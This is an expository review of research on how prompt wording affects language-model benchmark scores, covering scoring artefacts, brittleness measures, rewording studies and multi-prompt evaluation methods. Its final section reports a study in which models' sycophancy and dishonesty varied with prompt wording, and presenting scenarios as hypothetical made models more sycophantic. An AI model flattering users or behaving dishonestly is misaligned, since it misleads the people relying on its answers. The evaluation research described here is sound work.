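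With seven factors, this lowers the first model's overall score by only about 0.02. Instruction quality can lower the score more. If a better template raises accuracy from 35% to 55%, at least 120 of the 600 answers have to change, and kappa cannot be higher than 0.70. This penalty is less clearly unfair to the model, since a robust model would have done well with the poor template too.

Their remedy is to report main effects next to kappa, so that users can see whether changed answers came with higher accuracy. This helps users distinguish between models with the same main effect. In the example above, the first model's main effect is 10 points. Another model could have the same main effect by correcting 150 answers and spoiling 90, but at least 240 of its answers would have changed, so its kappa could be at most 0.40.

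The remedy is only partial because main effects are averages. If a factor improves accuracy in half of the setups and lowers it in the rest, its main effect can be zero, and the improvements look like pointless instability. The remedy also leaves the overall score unchanged, and people will use that score to rank models. It would be better to average only over the factors that should make no difference, and to report separately how many answers each of the other factors corrected and how many it made wrong.

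Weber and colleagues name several limits. The test covers one type of task, and models might be more or less consistent in other kinds of classification or when they write answers freely. The list of factors is far from complete. They also regret using a dataset as hard as ANLI, because their smaller models did poorly in many setups, which left little variation to analyse. If a factor seems to have no effect on a 7B model, the model's poor performance may be hiding the effect.

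They also call their treatment of instructions coarse. The experiment shows that some templates work much better than others but not which property of the wording is responsible, because the good and bad templates differ in length, order of parts and answer words all at once. The authors suggest a finer-grained study of instruction designs, perhaps with a similar method, to find out which properties matter.

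## Judging a benchmark score when the prompt may matter

Most benchmark scores come from a single prompt. If the score changes when someone rewords that prompt, the model may have given different answers, or the scoring program may have failed to recognise the same answers in a new form. Only the first is a fault in the model, so it makes sense to check the scoring before anything else.

### Is the scoring at fault?

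Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of what researchers call prompt sensitivity comes from how they score the answers. They tested four open and three commercial models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. Researchers conventionally score a multiple-choice question by taking the most probable permitted option as the model's answer, as Weber and colleagues did. Hua and colleagues compared this with using a second language model as a judge, which reads the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decides whether the reply matches the correct answer.

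On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the conventional scores of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the average score was 90% and the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between pairs of templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

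The judge helped less on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where the correlation for the same four models was only 0.50. Including the commercial models raises it to 0.90, but a high correlation is easier to get if those models score well above the open ones. Good scoring also doesn't always need a judge. On a mathematics benchmark, a rule-based program that recognises equivalent expressions gave the same correlation as the judge, 0.96.

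This objection mostly doesn't apply to the results of Weber and colleagues, because they got the same results when they let the models choose any word. The models' preferred word must therefore nearly always have been a permitted one, probably because the worked examples had shown them what an answer looks like. They give no figures for this check, though, and it would be most likely to fail in the cross-templates setups, where the examples use different answer words from the question.

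A judge would also not resolve the ambiguity in "Does It Follow That". If a model answers "no" where the answer key has "maybe", a judge comparing the two will mark it wrong too.

Comparing probabilities can even hide sensitivity to the prompt. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh points out that this method gives the model the list of options and only requires the right one to be slightly more probable than the rest. The score can therefore stay the same while what the model would write unaided changes a good deal. In Sadrieh's experiments, the gap between the best and worst templates was smaller with this method than when the models wrote their own answers. But Sadrieh scored the written answers by their overlap with a reference text, which can penalise a correct answer that uses different words, so some of the larger gap may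 be the kind of artefact Hua and colleagues describe.

What an answer is for also affects whether bad formatting counts as an artefact. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) asked eight open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and reply in JSON, a format that other programs can read. They used four wordings of the same instructions and ran each three times to separate the effect of wording from random variation. Most models usually chose the same category whatever the wording. But Qwen2.5-7B produced readable JSON 99% of the time with the original wording and only 31% with one paraphrase.

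A lenient judge would overlook that difference, as it should in a test of knowledge. But for a developer whose software has to read the reply, the model has failed two times in three. The 150-token limit may have cut some replies short, though a developer's software could have a similar limit.

For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had annotators mark one model's answers to 50 questions with all 12 templates. The 12 answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA. Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's accuracy hardly moved, 7 of the 50 questions were answered correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others, so the gains and losses must have largely cancelled out. This check would miss a switch from one wrong answer to another.

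### Separating the prompt from the difficulty of the questions

Some questions are hard for a model however one asks them, while others it gets right only with certain prompts. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate the two. Most of the authors work at Meta, and the latest revision is from October 2026. They took eight common benchmarks and altered the questions in ways meant to keep the correct answer the same, such as adding typos, quotation marks or a persona, or paraphrasing. They then split the variation in a model's results into two parts:

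$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar{p})^2}_{V_{\text{item}}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)}_{V_{\text{prompt}}}$$

$p_i$ is the share of prompt versions with which the model gets question $i$ right, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of $p_i$ over all $n$ questions, which is the model's overall accuracy. The left side is the total variance when a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. $V_{\text{item}}$ is large if the model gets some questions right and others wrong whichever version is used. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is large if changing the version often changes whether the model gets a question right. The brittleness score is $V_{\text{prompt}}$ divided by the total variance.

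Suppose a model always gets 40 of 100 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 40 right with half of the prompt versions. Its accuracy is 60%, so the total variance is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Each of the 40 unstable questions has a variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so $V_{\text{prompt}} = 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.10$. The brittleness score is $0.10/0.24$, or about 42%.

The score was about half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Because the score is a share of the variance, it can be misleading when accuracy is high and there is little variance to divide. A score of 25% is equivalent to 24 questions in 100 being coin flips at 60% accuracy, but only about five at 95% accuracy.

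The brittleness score is closely related to kappa. With many versions of the prompt, it is 1 minus the chance-corrected agreement between two versions picked at random, where two versions agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. *Brittlebench* can therefore be compared with *Flaw or Artifact?*. Hua and colleagues' human check gave kappas of 0.67 to 0.79 on the six benchmarks, which correspond to brittleness scores of about 19% to 30%. The two papers reach nearly opposite conclusions, but their numbers are not so far apart, especially since Romanou and colleagues also included typos and stray punctuation.

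The type of change matters a great deal. For each type, Romanou and colleagues found the version that did the most damage and averaged the loss over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding with spaces, quotation marks or new lines | Added personas, emotional phrases and so on | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
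| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

*Loss of accuracy in percentage points*

Paraphrasing did little harm to any of these models except GPT-5. The harm may have been small because another model, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases, and models may process such tidy text more easily. The typos were far more frequent than in most people's typing, because the default setting gave every word an even chance of being misspelled. According to human annotators and a model used as a judge, the altered questions almost always kept the information needed to answer them, but they may still have been harder to read.

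A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure makes the rankings look less stable than they are, because it counts any change of order, including swaps between neighbours with nearly equal scores. The rank correlations are more informative. Padding with quotation marks or new lines lowered them to between 0.63 and 0.67 when there were no worked examples, while splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation left them at about 0.9.

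Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once. They describe their prompt shares as upper bounds because a model that picks its words partly at random can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably makes it look weaker than it is in normal use. Reasoning may not help much, though. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss from three kinds of word-level change fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Both commercial models are from 2025, and stronger ones released since may do better.

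### Do size and training still help?

In 2023, larger models were more consistent by some measures, and instruction-tuned models were more consistent throughout. Later evidence on size is mixed. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), Kostić, Fallon and colleagues tested 23 models on three benchmarks after replacing words with synonyms or changing sentence structure. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and new sentence structures by 1.6. Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and the loss from synonyms, but they lost less on a reading test and a set of clinical cases.

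The MMLU result is weaker evidence against size than it looks, because the smallest models started at or below the 25% expected from guessing and their scores had almost no room to fall. The pattern is much less clear among capable models. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters lost 9.7 points, and one with 235 billion lost 9.4.

Some of the synonyms also changed the question. In one example, the correct answer, Maslow's "hierarchy of needs", became "ladder of necessities", although the rewriting instructions said to preserve technical terms. A model that knows the term well can lose more accuracy from such a change than one that was guessing.

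MMLU rankings hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of models, was 0.98 between the original and the synonym versions, so only two or three of the 253 pairs changed order. The 23 models ranged from very weak to very strong, and rewording a benchmark is unlikely to reverse a gap of 30 points. The six models in Brittlebench's ranking were probably closer together. A change of prompt is most likely to matter when comparing models with similar scores, which is also when people tend to rely on the exact score.

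Sadrieh found that, with the best training method for each model, answers to the same question varied at least twice as much across templates in models of about 1 billion parameters as in models of 8 billion. But training changed all the parameters of the small models and only a small set of added parameters in the large ones, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

Sadrieh's thesis also helps to explain why finding one good template is not enough. It compares two gaps. The first is between the templates with the best and worst average scores. The second is between the best and worst templates for each question, averaged over the questions. The two gaps would be equal if the same template were best for every question and the same one worst. On average, the first was less than half as large as the second, so 54% of the variation depended on the pairing of template and question.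 On ANLI, the dataset that Weber and colleagues used, the figure was above 70% for three of the four models. ANLI has 15 templates in the thesis, and having more templates makes it more likely that at least one will fail on a given question, but another dataset with 15 had much lower figures.

The obvious remedy is to train on several wordings of each task. In Sadrieh's experiments, mixing the wordings gave the best accuracy in three of the four models but did not reliably make answers more consistent. One possible reason is that different wordings change the same parameters in opposite directions. In a small Llama model, this happened for 57% of the parameters when at least two wordings of the same examples were compared. Sadrieh instead found the direction with the most support for each parameter and averaged only the changes in that direction. This nearly halved the variation per question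 in the two small models, but it did not give the 8-billion-parameter models the same advantage over other methods.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, varied the form of the question more drastically. They turned 11,842 multiple-choice questions into true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open versions. Before training, GLM4, a 9-billion-parameter model, answered 12% of the test questions correctly in all four forms. Training on all four raised this to 20%, while training on multiple-choice questions alone brought little benefit. Among the questions that the model solved in at least one form, the share it solved in all four rose by 35% relative to its starting value. This share is a better measure of consistency, because part of the overall gain came from solving more questions in at least one form.

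These studies show that instruction-tuned models are still sensitive to changes in the prompt, and that the variety of wordings in the training data probably matters as well as the amount. They did not repeat the 2023 comparison between LLaMA and Alpaca, so they don't overturn its finding that instruction tuning helps.

### Reporting a score over several prompts

Since we can't yet assume that any model's score is unaffected by the prompt, the alternative is to test each model with several prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues called for this in *State of What Art?* (2024). According to Sadrieh's summary, they collected over 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing an instruction could change both the models' scores and their ranking.

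Which score to report depends on who will use it. The average over many prompts is a sensible way to compare models in general. A company whose customers write their own prompts should also look at the low end, for instance the score that 95% of prompts exceed. A developer who can choose one prompt and keep it may care most about the best score. That developer should choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure its score on another, because otherwise some of its apparent advantage will be luck.

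Estimating the average score does not take very many prompts. If scores vary between templates with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average over ten randomly chosen templates has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave much the same spread and ranking on ARC-Challenge as over 100 did. The worst-case score is harder to estimate, because a dozen prompts may not include a bad one.

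Testing every question with every prompt soon requires a very large number of answers. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so 100 templates would require 1.4 million answers from each model, more than Weber, Bruni and Hupkes needed for their whole grid. Weber later helped develop PromptEval, a method that needs fewer answers, described in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024). PromptEval treats the results as a table with a row for each template and a column for each question. It tests only some of the cells and estimates the rest from how well each template does on other questions and how hard each question is with other templates. It then uses the completed table to estimate the whole spread of scores, including the low and high ends. Weber and colleagues prove that these estimates approach the true values as the number of tested cells grows.

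They used PromptEval to study 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates, to find the best prompt in a large pool, and to account for prompt sensitivity in a model that acts as judge. The last use matters for the proposal in *Flaw or Artifact?*, because a judge needs a prompt too. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results with two different judges, but changing the judge does not test whether the wording of its instructions affects the results.

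PromptEval is better suited to estimating accuracy than consistency. If much of the variation depends on the pairing of template and question, as in Sadrieh's experiments, many of its estimates for individual pairs will be wrong. Those errors should mostly cancel in a template's average score, but they would not cancel in kappa. Measuring consistency still requires asking the same questions with more than one prompt, though a few hundred questions may be enough.

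### Rewording tests of alignment

The same problem affects tests of whether a model is honest or flatters its users. These tests often consist of a few carefully written scenarios, and the result may depend on their exact wording. In mid-2026, a small team spent five days testing this on 14 models, using 26 prompt variations from three evaluations, which covered honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

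Their most useful idea was a control in which they ran each original prompt 20 times to see how much a model's behaviour changed when the wording stayed the same. In the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost every model's behaviour more than repetition did. The difference was less clear in the other two tests. The team found no general tendency for more capable models to be steadier, or for deeper changes to the prompt to have larger effects. The one consistent result was that presenting a situation as hypothetical made models more sycophantic, though doing so arguably changes the question being asked.

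Noisy results were to be expected with only two or three original prompts per test and four runs of each variation. If a model behaves dishonestly half the time, its average over four runs has a standard error of 25 percentage points, compared with 11 points over 20 runs. A rewording would therefore need a very large effect to stand out. A fair control also has to compare equal numbers of runs, because an average of four runs varies more than an average of 20 even if the wording has no effect.
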